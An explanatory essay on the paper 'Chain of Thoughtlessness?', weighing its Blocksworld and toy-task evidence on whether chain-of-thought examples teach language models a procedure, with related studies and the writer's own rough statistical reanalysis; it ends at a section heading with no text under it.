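# "Chain of Thoughtlessness?": testing whether chain-of-thought prompts teach language models to plan

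## The claim that worked examples teach a model a procedure

*Chain of Thoughtlessness* examines whether a language model can learn a problem-solving procedure from examples in its prompt, the text a user gives it. Kaya Stechly, Karthik Valmeekam and Subbarao Kambhampati, computer scientists at Arizona State University, posted the paper in May 2024, presented it at the machine learning conference NeurIPS that year and revised it in March 2025. They gave models a few solved problems, with every step written out, and tested whether the models could then solve larger problems of the same kind. In their tests, the examples helped much only when they closely resembled the problem at hand, and they helped less as the problems grew larger than those in the examples. The researchers concluded that pattern matching explains the gains better than a learned procedure does. They tested models from 2023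 and 2024, so their results apply to that generation.

*Chain of Thoughtlessness?* tests chain-of-thought prompting, which asks a model to write intermediate steps before its answer, usually by showing it examples with such steps. Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, illustrated the technique with school arithmetic. Their prompt gives an example question and its answer, then asks a new question. In the example, Roger has 5 tennis balls and buys 2 cans of 3, and the question is how many he has now. The new question is how many apples a cafeteria has if it had 23, used 20 and bought 6 more. When the example gives only the answer, 11, the model answers 27. When the example also gives the steps (Roger started with 5, 2 cans of 3 make 6, and 5 + 6 = 11), the model works out that 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9, which is right. The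 examples don't change the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Researchers call this in-context learning, in which a model uses material in its prompt to do a task better.

### The case that it works

Wei and colleagues at Google wrote eight such examples by hand and gave them to the company's PaLM model, which has 540 billion weights. Its accuracy on GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems, rose from 17.9% to 56.9%. In controls on PaLM and an older Google model, LaMDA, having the model print a row of dots in place of the steps gave no gain, and neither did putting the reasoning after the answer. So extra output alone does not explain the improvement. Examples by three different writers all beat the baseline on LaMDA, which suggests that the style of the steps matters less than their presence. Models much smaller than about 100 billion weights gained little or nothing.

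Wei and colleagues came closest to teaching a procedure with a toy task in which the model joins the last letters of the words in a name, so that "Amy Brown" gives "yn". Given worked examples with only two-word names, PaLM solved about 99% of two-word names, 94.8% of three-word names and 63.0% of four-word names. Examples without steps failed on the longer names. Wei and colleagues counted this as length generalization, meaning success on problems that need more steps than the examples did. That is fair, since the prompt contained no four-word name, but accuracy fell steeply with only two extra words.

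Their wording supports two views of what the examples do. They write that models "can learn via a few examples", but they also describe the method as unlocking an ability. Wei and Zhou (2022), in *Language Models Perform Reasoning via Chain of Thought*, a plain-language account for Google's research blog, lean towards unlocking when they write that a few examples in the prompt "elicit" the thought process. The original paper leaves open whether the network is "reasoning" at all.

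In *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022) removed the worked examples and began the model's answer with "Let's think step by step", a method they named zero-shot chain of thought. With OpenAI's text-davinci-002, this raised accuracy from 10.4% to 40.7% on GSM8K and from 17.7% to 78.7% on MultiArith, another set of arithmetic word problems. Eight worked examples raised the same model's accuracy on GSM8K to 48.7%, so the phrase alone produced roughly four fifths of that improvement. The phrase contains no numbers and no method, so it cannot have taught the model arithmetic. It also raised accuracy on the letter task with four-word names from 0.2% to 57.6%, not far below PaLM's result with two-word examples, though the comparison is loose because the models differ.

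Kojima and colleagues concluded that broad abilities "may be extracted by simple prompting". They also noticed that worked examples help less when their questions are of a different type from the question being asked. This is hard to reconcile with the view that the examples teach a general skill.

The strongest evidence that worked examples can teach a procedure comes from Zhou, Nova and colleagues (2022), in *Teaching Algorithmic Reasoning via In-context Learning*. They reasoned that ordinary examples might fail because they are ambiguous. In 182 + 376, the units give no carry and the tens give a carry of 1. A reader who did not already know addition could infer either that digits summing to more than 9 produce a carry or that the tens column always does. So Zhou and colleagues wrote "algorithmic prompts", which spell out each step, including an equation for the carry, so that they can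 be read only one way.

They gave three such examples to Codex, an OpenAI model for code, with answers of at most five digits, and then asked for sums with answers of up to 19 digits. At 19 digits Codex got 90.5% right, against 9.5% with plain question-and-answer examples. They stopped at 19 because longer sums began to overflow the amount of text the model could handle. Other tasks showed similar gaps:

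| Task | Length tested | Algorithmic prompt | Best baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 19 digits | 90.5% | 9.5% |
| Subtraction | 14 digits | 65.6% | 16.7% |
| Multiplication | 7 digits | 79.7% | 5.5% |
| Parity (is the number of ones in a list odd or even?) | 20 entries | 95.0% | 50.0% |

*Teaching language models to reason algorithmically* (Zhou and Sedghi, 2023) then tested whether Codex was following the examples or merely taking them as a cue to add in its own way. Accuracy fell to nearly zero when every worked step in the examples contained a deliberate error, but barely changed when only a minority of steps did. Whenever the final sum was right, all the intermediate steps were right as well. The paper concludes that the model is "indeed solving the task by executing an input-agnostic algorithm", meaning one that works the same way whatever the numbers are.

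This is good evidence that a sufficiently detailed prompt can steer a model through a procedure on problems far longer than the examples. But it covers only one model and a few arithmetic tasks that training text explains many times, so "taught" may be too strong a word even here. It also doesn't support the same claim about ordinary chain-of-thought prompting, because in the same addition experiment, accuracy with ordinary worked examples fell as the sums got longer.

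### Teaching a procedure and bringing out an ability

This literature conflates two claims. The first is that the model learns a method from worked examples and applies it to new cases. The second is that writing out steps brings out an ability the model already has from training, and the examples mostly prompt it to start writing. Both predict higher scores, so a higher score on GSM8K does little to show which is correct.

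The two accounts lead to different predictions on other points. If examples teach a procedure, their content should matter a great deal, and a correct general method should carry over to every problem it covers. If they only bring out an ability the model already has, a short phrase without examples should produce much of the improvement, and stronger models should need examples less. Kojima's result fits this second account. So does a later paper, as *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (2025) reports that traditional worked examples give little benefit to the open models of mid-2025. The planted errors in the Codex experiment fit the teaching account.

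Individual researchers have argued for both views. In his slide deck *Teach Language Models to Reason* (2023), Denny Zhou, a co-author of the original Google paper, proposes to teach models "like teaching kids" and says that one demonstration is enough for the letter task, as it is for humans. In his later lecture slides, *LLM Reasoning Stanford CS 25*, he rejects the common belief that pretrained models cannot reason without special prompting or further training.

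Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati tested the claim that worked examples teach a model a procedure. Even if models fail to learn a procedure this way, writing out steps may well be useful.

### Why the test needed problems of adjustable size

Unlike a stock of remembered solutions, a procedure applies to problems of any size. Zhou and colleagues themselves say that a model that has learned an algorithm and executes it properly should not get worse as the input gets longer. The obvious test is therefore to measure accuracy on increasingly large problems of the same kind.

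GSM8K is a fixed collection of problems, so it offers no way to turn a three-step problem into the same problem with thirty steps. Zhou and colleagues made a harder version of 50 of its questions by enlarging the numbers, which complicates the arithmetic but does not lengthen the chain of reasoning. The problems are also of a very common kind. In *Can LLMs Reason & Plan?*, a talk from April 2024, Kambhampati pointed out that training text for grade-school word problems contains solutions and even corrections of common mistakes. A correct answer may therefore depend more on memorization than on the prompt.

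Another problem is that GSM8K scoring checks only the final number, which a model can get right through faulty reasoning. Wei and colleagues read 50 of LaMDA's correct answers and found the reasoning sound in nearly all of them. One exception was a problem about 36 penguins, in which a third go swimming and another third go in to eat. The model calculated that 12 were swimming and 12 were eating, then gave 12 as the number left without subtracting. That answer happens to be correct. Catching such cases required a person to read each solution, which is impractical for thousands of long ones.

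Planning puzzles avoid both difficulties. In Blocksworld, a long-standing test problem in AI planning research, a player moves blocks from a starting arrangement to a goal arrangement. The player can pick up a block from the table, unstack a block from another block, put down the held block on the table, or stack it on another block. The hand holds only one block at a time. It can take only a clear block, meaning one with nothing on top of it, and can stack only onto a clear block. A program can generate instances with three blocks or thirty under the same rules.

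A valid plan is a sequence of actions in which every action is allowed when the player takes it and the goal holds at the end. Take three blocks, with B on A, and A and C on the table. The goal is to have A on B and C on A. A checking program starts from that arrangement, confirms that the conditions for the first action hold, updates the arrangement, and moves on to the next action:

| Action | What must hold first | Arrangement afterwards |
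|---|---|---|
| 1. Unstack B from A | Hand empty; B on A; B clear | B in hand; A and C on the table |
| 2. Put down B | B in hand | A, B and C on the table; hand empty |
| 3. Pick up A | Hand empty; A on the table; A clear | A in hand; B and C on the table |
| 4. Stack A on B | A in hand; B clear | A on B; B and C on the table; hand empty |
| 5. Pick up C | Hand empty; C on the table; C clear | C in hand; A on B; B on the table |
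| 6. Stack C on A | C in hand; A clear | C on A; A on B; B on the table; hand empty |

After step 6, the checker compares the arrangement with the goal. A is on B and C is on A, so the plan is valid. A plan that opened with "pick up A" would fail at the first step because B is still on A. A plan that stopped after step 4 would break no rules but would fail because C would still be on the table. The checker doesn't compare plans with a reference answer, so it accepts any plan that works, including a roundabout one. The Arizona group uses VAL, a standard plan-checking program, for this.

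Blocksworld also suits a study of teaching because it can be solved with a short procedure. The solver puts every block on the table, then builds the goal stacks from the bottom up. This works for any instance, however many blocks it has, and Kambhampati notes in his slides that the resulting plan is never more than twice as long as the shortest one.

### Kambhampati's wider position

The study is part of a longer argument that language models cannot reliably plan, or check plans, by themselves. Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024) make this argument in *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks*, where they describe what models do as approximate retrieval of plans from training text. They report that, on average, only about 12% of the plans GPT-4 produced ran without error and reached the goal. On Blocksworld, with one solved example in the prompt, its success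 rate was 34.3%. The rate fell to 4.3% when they kept the puzzle the same but replaced the names of its actions with misleading words such as "feast" and "attack". They propose using language models to suggest candidate plans, which a separate, dependable checker accepts or sends back. These figures predate o1, the reasoning model OpenAI released in September 2024.

In his April talk, Kambhampati narrows this to a question about prompts. He treats it as agreed that worked examples give the model extra knowledge about the problem, but he disputes how general that knowledge can be and still help. General advice takes a person little effort to write, but the model then has to work out how it applies to the case at hand. Advice for one narrow type of puzzle leaves the model much less to work out, but someone has to write new advice for every type.

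## The Blocksworld experiments and how closely the examples had to match

Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati turned this trade-off into an experiment. They wrote five chain-of-thought prompts for Blocksworld, ranging from a phrase that fits any problem to examples that fit one narrow kind of stack. Every prompt stated the rules of the puzzle and then added some help:

| Prompt | Help it adds | Problems it should cover |
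|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot chain of thought | The phrase "let's think step by step", with no examples | Any problem |
| Progression proof | An explanation of what makes a plan valid, plus examples that give, for each action, the arrangement before it, the reason it is legal and the arrangement after it | Any planning problem written in PDDL, the standard language for such problems |
| Universal algorithm | Examples that put every block on the table, then build the goal stacks | Any Blocksworld problem |
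| Stacking | Examples in which all blocks start on the table and must form one specified stack | Table-to-stack problems |
| Lexicographic stacking | The same, with the goal stack always in alphabetical order | Alphabetical table-to-stack problems |

In a simple stacking problem, blocks A, B, C and D all start on the table, and the goal is to have D on A, A on C and C on B. The solver has to notice that B belongs at the bottom, because the goal doesn't put B on anything, and then put C on B, A on C and D on A. The stacking examples work through this kind of problem, and the universal algorithm examples do the same after taking apart any towers that exist at the start. The progression proof examples explain that the player may pick up C because C is clear and the hand is empty. But the same is true of A, B and D at that point, and the examples give no reason for starting with C.

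The examples had two or three blocks, and the test problems had 3 to 20. A three-block table-to-stack problem takes four actions, two for each block above the bottom one. A 20-block problem takes 38 actions, which repeat the same two steps of picking up the next block and stacking it.

The researchers tested OpenAI's GPT-4 (released in March 2023) and GPT-4-Turbo (November 2023), and Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus (March 2024). None is a reasoning model, which is a model trained, largely by reinforcement learning, to write out long reasoning before answering.

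### Each prompt on its own kind of problem

In one study, the researchers tested each prompt on the problems it was meant to cover. They tested the universal algorithm prompt on Blocksworld problems that could start with towers, and the stacking prompt only on problems where every block started separately on the table. The models solved 13 to 17 of the 17 problems with the lexicographic prompt, the narrowest of the five.

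All three models solved alphabetical stacking problems well beyond the heights in their examples. Each height has only one alphabetical stack, so 17 different problems must span almost the whole range from 3 to 20 blocks, and even the weakest model solved 13. These counts are evidence against the claim in a May 2024 TechTalks article, *How far can you trust chain-of-thought prompting?*, that a model shown how to stack four blocks alphabetically would most likely fail with 20.

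The models may not have needed much of a procedure to stack blocks in alphabetical order, though. The alphabet is very common in training text, so a model that starts at the right letter can continue from there and hardly needs to use the goal. In an ordinary table-to-stack problem, the order is arbitrary, and the model has to look up each next block in the goal.

This study also can't establish how much a prompt's narrowness matters, because the problems became easier as the prompts became narrower. Unlike arbitrary Blocksworld problems, table-to-stack problems don't require taking towers apart. If the stacking prompt outscores the universal algorithm prompt, the reason could be better examples or simpler problems.

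### Four prompts on the same problems

The researchers' other study removes that difficulty. They gave the models the same 261 table-to-stack problems with every prompt except the lexicographic one. The zero-shot row in this table is the baseline, with no worked examples:

| Prompt | GPT-4-Turbo | Claude 3 Opus | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 19.1% | 10.0% | 3.8% |
| Progression proof | 15.3% | 4.6% | 6.9% |
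| Universal algorithm | 37.1% | 37.1% | 51.3% |
| Stacking | 40.6% | 24.5% | 59.3% |

A classical planner, which is a conventional program that searches for a sequence of actions leading to the goal, solved 100%.

Neither adding "let's think step by step" nor using the progression proof prompt brought meaningful improvement, and with progression proof, two of the three models scored lower than they had without any examples. The two prompts that demonstrate a way of solving Blocksworld made a large difference. GPT-4 had the worst baseline of the three models and the best results with both of those prompts. With the stacking prompt, it solved about 155 problems, up from about 10.

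These gains shrank as the goal stack grew taller than those in the examples. TechTalks says accuracy fell drastically no matter how specific the prompt was. That overstates the result if it includes the lexicographic prompt, but it matches what the researchers report for arbitrary stacks.

These size limits apply to models of that period. *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* (2026) reproduces a reasoning trace in which a model, given a Blocksworld problem with blocks numbered as high as 50, lists the seven blocks it has to clear away to reach the one it needs.

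The researchers also tried self-consistency, a method that runs the model several times on the same problem and keeps the most frequent answer. Even with five samples per problem, the models did not generalize to the taller stacks.

A rough calculation, which is not from the paper, suggests why. A table-to-stack problem has only one shortest plan, since the blocks must be stacked in a fixed order, so correct runs will usually agree with each other. Suppose that wrong plans never agree, which is the best case for voting, and that ties are broken at random. With five samples, a model that finds the right plan 30% of the time would then reach about 54%, while one that finds it 5% of the time would reach only about 6%. Voting can therefore help a lot at stack heights where the model is often right, but it barely helps where the model is nearly always wrong.

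### The argument against a learned procedure

Table-to-stack problems are among the easiest planning problems. All the blocks start on the table, no move has to be undone later, and the goal specifies the whole finished stack. A person who can follow a three-block example can solve a 20-block problem with some patience. The universal algorithm also solves these problems, but its first half, unstacking the blocks, isn't needed.

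A model that had learned the method from its prompt should therefore solve nearly all of the problems, whether the stacks were tall or short and whether its examples began with towers or loose blocks. None of the three models came close. The best result was three in five problems solved, and accuracy fell as the stacks got taller. The progression proof prompt, whose worked examples apply most widely, improved accuracy little or not at all.

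According to Stechly and colleagues, the models needed examples that resembled the problem. A stacking example is a short run of "pick up" and "stack" actions, and the correct answer to a new table-to-stack problem is a longer run of the same actions with different letters. A model can get quite far by copying the example's form and changing the letters. The researchers argue that the benefit disappears as the answer becomes less similar to the example. They also argue that if chain-of-thought prompting taught reasoning that generalizes, it should produce "robust and maintainable improvements" on something as simple as Blocksworld.

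"Chain of Thoughtlessness?" also argues that the prompts require different amounts of human labour. A program can generate progression proof examples for any planning problem without a good method for solving that type of problem, so these examples take almost no human work. The universal algorithm prompt needs a person who knows a general method for Blocksworld and can write it out correctly. The stacking prompt needs new examples for each narrow class of problems, and the user must also recognize which class a new problem belongs to.

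If prompts work only when their examples closely match the problem, people have to do much of the thinking that the model was supposed to do. The results are also worse than those a classical planner produces from the rules alone. This is a serious objection to the idea that a few demonstrations teach a general skill, and it would hold even if nobody could explain what happens inside the model.

### Generality or missing advice?

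GPT-4 scored 6.9% with progression proof and 51.3% with the universal algorithm prompt. This gap does not establish that a general method is harder to teach than a narrow one, because the two prompts also demonstrate different things. Progression proof shows how to check that each action in a finished plan is legal, while the universal algorithm prompt shows how to find the plan. A person new to Blocksworld might learn the rules thoroughly from progression proof and still have to invent a strategy. Its failure shows that examples of checking plans did not teach these models to plan.

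Comparing the universal algorithm prompt with the stacking prompt is a much cleaner test. Both demonstrate a method that works, and on table-to-stack problems both methods build the stack from the bottom. The main difference is that the universal algorithm prompt's examples also cover problems that start with towers. If the benefit depends on the examples closely resembling the problem, the stacking prompt should produce clearly better results on table-to-stack problems.

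The results in *Chain of Thoughtlessness* don't support its claim that only the most specific prompt keeps the gain on these problems. Compared with the zero-shot baseline, GPT-4 gained 55.5 points with the stacking prompt and 47.5 with the more general universal algorithm prompt, which therefore kept about 86% of the improvement. For GPT-4-Turbo, it kept about 84%. Claude 3 Opus scored 12.6 points higher with the universal algorithm prompt than with the stacking prompt. Averaged over the three models, accuracy was nearly the same, at 41.8% for the universal algorithm prompt and 41.5% for the stacking prompt.

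The paper reports no error bars, but the number of test problems allows a rough estimate. The standard error is the typical size of the chance variation in a measured figure. For an accuracy *p* on *N* problems, it is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*N*), or about 3 percentage points for each of GPT-4's two scores. If the two sets of results are independent, the standard error of the difference is about 4.3 points. GPT-4's gap of 8 points is then 1.8 standard errors, just below the usual threshold of two. GPT-4-Turbo's gap of 3.5 points is less than one standard error. Claude's gap is a little over three standard errors, so the clearest of the three differences goes against the paper's claim.

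Treating the results as independent probably understates the evidence for the 8-point gap. Both prompts were tested on the same problems and both did worse on tall stacks, so they presumably failed on many of the same ones, which makes a difference between them easier to detect. By the same rough arithmetic, the gap would exceed two standard errors if the two prompts disagreed (one right, the other wrong) on fewer than about 110 of the 261 problems. The gap may well be real for GPT-4, but it is still small compared with the gains that both prompts share, which range from about 4.5 standard errors above the baseline (Claude with stacking) to about 17 (GPT-4 with stacking). None of these calculations accounts for the wording of the prompts, and a different set of examples for the same method could also shift the scores.

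This weakens the argument about labour but doesn't remove it. Someone still had to know a method for Blocksworld and write it out, and progression proof, the alternative that took less work, failed. But there was little reason to also write separate examples for table-to-stack problems, and for Claude they would have made the results worse.

### How far past the examples the gains reached

The overall scores also limit how quickly the gains can have faded. A model that could solve only problems of the size in its examples, at most three blocks, would score about 6% if the test were split evenly among the 18 sizes from 3 to 20 blocks. The split can't be exactly even, because 261 isn't divisible by 18. One guess that fits the total is that the test had six three-block problems, the number of ways to order three blocks in a stack, and 15 problems at each of the 17 larger sizes. If that is right,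 the model would score only 2.3%.

GPT-4 scored 59.3% with the stacking prompt. Even if it solved every problem with up to seven blocks, it must also have solved around 45% of those with 8 to 20 blocks to reach that total, under either assumption about the sizes. A model that solved everything up to 13 blocks and nothing above would score about the same, though GPT-4's actual decline was more gradual. GPT-4 was building many stacks more than twice as tall as any in its examples.

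The same reasoning supports a weaker conclusion about Claude 3 Opus, which had the lowest score with the stacking prompt (24.5%). It must have solved at least some problems with seven or more blocks. With the universal algorithm prompt, it solved about one and a half times as many problems.

The researchers write that the improvements "quickly deteriorate" once stacks are taller than those in the examples. That may be a fair description of Claude's results with the stacking prompt, but it is hard to reconcile with GPT-4's score of 59.3% on a test in which the great majority of stacks were taller than any in the prompt.

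## Whether failure on longer problems shows that no algorithm was learned

Performance declined on taller stacks, which is the main reason Stechly and colleagues doubt that the models learned a procedure. That decline could be due to something peculiar to Blocksworld, so *Chain of Thoughtlessness* also reports tests of GPT-4-Turbo on three simpler tasks. Two of them come from the paper in which Wei and colleagues first argued for worked examples.

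### Coins, letters and one-digit sums

In the coin task, a coin starts heads up, several people in turn flip it or leave it alone, and the model must say whether it is still heads up. The letter task extends Wei and colleagues' task of joining the last letters of words to longer lists. The arithmetic task uses nested expressions such as 3 / (9 − (5 + (1))), which equals 1. The researchers kept only expressions in which every intermediate result lies between 1 and 9, so no single step is hard.

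The problems ran from 1 to 28 people, 1 to 20 words and 1 to 29 operations, with 40 problems at each size. One variant of the letter task asks for the last vowel of each word. Another asks for one letter from each word, chosen by the word's place in the list, so the third word supplies its third letter. The arithmetic variant adds a reminder that every intermediate answer has one digit.

| Prompt | Coins | Last letters | Last vowels | *n*th letter of *n*th word | Arithmetic | Arithmetic with reminder |
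|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No examples or steps | 56.4% | 10.0% | 5.8% | 1.8% | 24.1% | 45.6% |
| "Let's think step by step" | 95.7% | 52.5% | – | – | 56.1% | 42.8% |
| Worked examples | 98.9% | 51.1% | 27.0% | 26.0% | 50.4% | 69.3% |
| Examples labelled "incorrect" | 96.8% | 48.2% | – | – | – | – |

Guessing scores 50% on the coin problems, so without steps the model was barely better than chance. With worked examples, it made no mistakes with up to four people. On a set with longer problems, its accuracy first fell below 90% at 31 people. Stechly and colleagues treat this as an exception, like the alphabetical stacks, because the task takes little more than counting. But the examples demonstrate exactly that procedure, which is to count the flips and check whether the total is odd.

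Accuracy on letters and arithmetic fell much sooner. On the longest lists of words, worked examples did no better than asking for the answer directly. Even so, the examples, which had one to three words or operations, improved accuracy on much longer problems. A model that solved every problem of those sizes and nothing larger would score 15% on letters and about 10% on arithmetic. Given its actual totals, GPT-4-Turbo must have solved at least 42% of the longer letter problems and 45% of the longer arithmetic problems. Lucky guesses may explain some of the correct arithmetic answers, since there are only nine possible answers, but almost none of the correct letter answers.

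### Right letters, wrong strings

The researchers also examined the errors in the long letter answers. Worked examples consistently brought the answers closer to the correct string in Levenshtein distance, the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one string into another. The answers contained all the right letters and no others, but in the wrong order or number. Stechly and colleagues take this as evidence that the examples change the style of a model's output without teaching it a method.

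Imitating the style of the examples would produce a string of letters, but the model wrote the right letters, which requires using the end of each word. Names tend to end in the same few letters, which makes this evidence a little weaker. The failure more likely comes from the joining step. The examples find the last letters one at a time and then join them all at once, so that "l" and "h" become "lh". With 20 words, the model has to put 20 letters in order at once, and the examples never break that step into smaller ones.

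One printed response to the *n*th-letter task is better evidence of a failure to learn. The words are "Analy Daniel". The first letter of "Analy" is *a* and the second letter of "Daniel" is *a*, so the answer should be "aa". The model finds both letters, but then returns to "Analy" for its third letter, to "Daniel" for its fourth, and keeps cycling through the two words until it has six letters, "aaaiye". (It also gets the sixth letter of "Daniel" wrong, which is *l*.)

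Length can't have caused this failure, because one of the prompt's examples, "Beautiful Ash", also has two words. The model applied the rule for choosing letters but missed the rule for stopping. The error is partly due to the instructions, which use "and so forth" without specifying where to stop, but the example shows where clearly enough.

### The argument from size

From the results on larger problems, the researchers reason roughly as follows:

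1. A model that has learned a procedure can apply it to larger problems.
2. GPT-4-Turbo's accuracy falls as the problems grow.
3. Accumulated slips can't explain the fall, because the model performs the individual steps perfectly.
4. So the model has failed to learn the procedure from its examples.

The claim about slips answers an explanation from Dziri, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Faith and Fate*, who studied similar failures in multiplication and logic puzzles. Suppose a model gets any one step wrong with probability ε, and recovers from an earlier mistake by luck with probability at most *c*. Its chance *s*ₙ of being right after *n* steps then satisfies

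*s*ₙ ≤ (1 − ε)*s*ₙ₋₁ + *c*(1 − *s*ₙ₋₁).

If a model gets each step wrong independently with probability ε and rarely recovers by luck, its chance of solving an n-step problem is close to (1 − ε)ⁿ, which shrinks quickly as n grows. A model that gets 99% of its steps right will complete 20 steps without a mistake about 82% of the time. At 97.5% per step, that drops to about 60%.

Stechly and colleagues checked this by testing the arithmetic steps on their own. There are 118 calculations that combine two one-digit numbers into a one-digit result: 36 additions, 36 subtractions, 23 multiplications and 23 divisions. GPT-4-Turbo, GPT-4, GPT-3.5-Turbo and two versions of Meta's Llama 3 solved all of them at various settings of temperature, which controls how random the output is. They conclude that, at least for these problems, "the issue isn't due to accumulating error", and attribute the failure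 to the models' inability to learn the algorithm from demonstrations.

### What the 118 sums leave out

The sums are only part of the procedure. The worked example solves 2 / (4 − (9 − (6))) by finding the innermost bracket, simplifying 9 − 6 to 3 and rewriting the expression as 2 / (4 − (3)). It repeats this to get 2 / (1), and then 2. In every round, the model has to locate the right bracket, copy everything else and put the new number in the right place, and the 118 sums test none of these steps.

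The copying grows much faster than the number of sums. A problem with three operations has four numbers, and the method involves writing out four numbers, then three, then two, for a total of nine. A problem with 29 operations involves writing out 464. Suppose a model never gets a sum wrong and copies each number correctly 99.5% of the time, and any copying mistake spoils the answer. It would solve 96% of the three-operation problems but 10% of those with 29 operations. Over the whole test it would score about 53%, close to GPT-4-Turbo's 50.4%.

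A model could have learned the whole method, passed the 118-sum check and still got a score like this, though this rough calculation, which is not from the paper, doesn't establish that copying was the problem.

The reminder about single digits supports the same conclusion. It raised accuracy with worked examples from 50.4% to 69.3% without changing the problems or the method. This may be because the reminder helps the model notice when it has misread a bracket, since a misreading will often produce a fraction or a two-digit number.

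A perfect score on 118 separate sums also doesn't guarantee a negligible error rate. A model with a 97.5% chance of getting each sum right would get all 118 right about one time in 20. Repeating the test at several temperatures makes such luck less likely, but the model still does each sum separately, without a long solution before it.

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, gave models a list of five-letter words, each paired with a number. Each turn, the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The task required no outside knowledge, and the models did not have to devise a plan. All but the two smallest models were nearly perfect on the first turn, yet even the best of this group, Qwen3-32B, fell below 50% accuracy within 15 turns. If its error rate had been constant, its accuracy on each turn would have been below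 about 95.5%, well below its accuracy on the first turn.

The error rate rose as the task went on. When Sinha and colleagues planted mistakes in the earlier turns, the models made more mistakes later. This happened even with larger models, but not with reasoning models. The researchers conclude that failure on long tasks "should not be misinterpreted as the inability to reason". Their experiment doesn't show whether GPT-4-Turbo had learned the bracket method in 2024. But it weakens the argument that a model must lack the algorithm if it performs single steps perfectly and fails on longer problems, because the researchers gave these models the method and accuracy still fell.

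Newer work also suggests that models can fail for reasons other than bad arithmetic or a missing algorithm. *When LLMs Stop Following Steps* (2026) tests 15 models on arithmetic procedures spelled out in full in the prompt. Failures often coincided with missing answers, stopping too early and losing track of intermediate values. This supports Stechly and colleagues' view that arithmetic errors don't explain every failure, but these models didn't have to infer the procedure from examples.

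A steep decline on longer problems is not inevitable either. *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs* (2026) describes a model executing MD5, a standard function that reduces a file to a short fingerprint, through 196 calls to software tools. The tools did the calculations, but the model had to call them in order and pass four exact values from each call to the next.

### Knowing a method and carrying it out

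Someone who gets many long sums wrong when adding by hand may still know how to add. Cognitive scientists separate competence, the underlying ability, from performance, what someone manages on a given occasion. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (2024) argues that researchers warn against inferring a language model's competence from good performance, but seldom against inferring incompetence from bad performance. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) makes the same point, and lists prompt format and context length among the things that can hide an ability.

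If we treat every wrong answer as a slip, no result could count against the claim that a model knows the method. With a person, we usually have other evidence, such as whether they can state the rule and find their own mistakes. A model's written steps could provide similar evidence.

In *Exploring Length Generalization in Large Language Models* (2022), Anil, Wu and colleagues at Google fine-tuned models (trained them further) to work through the coin task or a similar one in writing. A model trained on solutions alone made mistakes even in the early steps of problems longer than those in training, which suggests that it had learned a method tied to the training lengths. When a model was trained with a few solved examples before each problem, its error rate per step stayed roughly constant, which suggests that it had learned a general method and occasionally made mistakes in applying it.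 Stechly and colleagues report accuracy on final answers, which can't distinguish between these two explanations.

Dziri and colleagues did examine the individual steps, and their results partly support the pattern-matching view. They separated steps calculated wrongly from steps calculated correctly on wrong inputs. The second kind was usually more common, as expected if errors compound. But when models multiplied four-digit by two-digit numbers, a size absent from their training data, 82.3% of the correct final answers came after working that contained at least one error, so the models can't have reached those answers by carrying out the written method correctly. The models also did better on problems whose partial calculations had appeared more often in training.

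Falling accuracy can even be evidence of reasoning. In *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought*, Prabhakar, Griffiths and McCoy (2024) had GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3.1 decode words in which every letter had been shifted a fixed number of places along the alphabet. Accuracy fell as the shift grew, then rose again between 20 and 25. A lookup of memorized answers would not produce this pattern, but it makes sense if the models sometimes count in the shorter direction, because moving back 25 places is the same as moving forward one.

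Memorization also affected accuracy, which jumped at a shift of 13, the shift that requires the most counting but is by far the most common on the internet. GPT-4 did much better when the answer was a familiar word. Prabhakar and colleagues conclude that the models combine memorization with a noisy form of genuine reasoning. For models of GPT-4's generation, this seems more plausible than either pure pattern matching or a cleanly executed algorithm.

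### Whether the examples taught anything

*Chain of Thoughtlessness* makes a stronger case that the models didn't learn a procedure from the examples than that they had no procedure. On the letter problems, "let's think step by step" scored 52.5% with no examples, against 51.1% with correct examples and 48.2% with examples labelled incorrect. With about 800 problems per prompt, chance could easily produce differences of this size. On arithmetic, the phrase alone beat the worked examples by 5.7 points, which is harder to attribute to chance.

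Failure on longer problems is evidence against the claim that the examples in the prompt taught the model an algorithm. It doesn't show whether the model had already learned a procedure in training and needed only a cue to write out the steps.

Earlier experiments also found that bad examples did little to reduce models' performance. Schaeffer, Pistunova and colleagues (2023), in *Invalid Logic, Equivalent Gains*, rewrote worked examples for 23 difficult tasks so that the reasoning made no sense. One included the step that if tomorrow is 11/12/2019, then today is 11/12/2018. On average, Codex did nearly as well with these as with valid examples, and better than with no reasoning. They tested only one model, and their nonsensical examples still ended in correct answers, so the model could have learned something from those answers. *Towards Understanding Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (2022) reports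 a similar result on school arithmetic, and models' reasoning after invalid examples looked much like their reasoning after valid ones.

*Chain of Thoughtlessness* never describes its "incorrect" examples, so it is less clear what they were. Its appendix prints one coin-flip prompt, labelled as chain of thought. In two of the prompt's three examples, the reasoning correctly concludes that the coin is tails up and the answer is no, but the answer line reads "yes". This may be the "incorrect" prompt under the wrong label, or the ordinary prompt with a mistake in it.

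The result is striking in both cases, unless the mistake is only in the printed version. GPT-4-Turbo scored at least 96.8% after reading examples that contradict themselves. If it had answered "yes" even when the coin was tails up, as in the examples, it would have scored about 50%.

Bad examples can lower accuracy. When every worked step in Zhou and Sedghi's addition prompts contained an error, Codex's accuracy fell close to zero. The prompts spelled out each rule in detail, so a model that followed them had little opportunity to use its own way of adding.

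The *n*th-letter task could have been the best test of whether worked examples teach an algorithm, since training text is unlikely to contain such an odd rule. The examples raised accuracy from 1.8% to 26.0%, but the paper gives no result for "let's think step by step" on this task, so the gain could have come from the examples or just from writing out the steps.

### What written steps let a model compute

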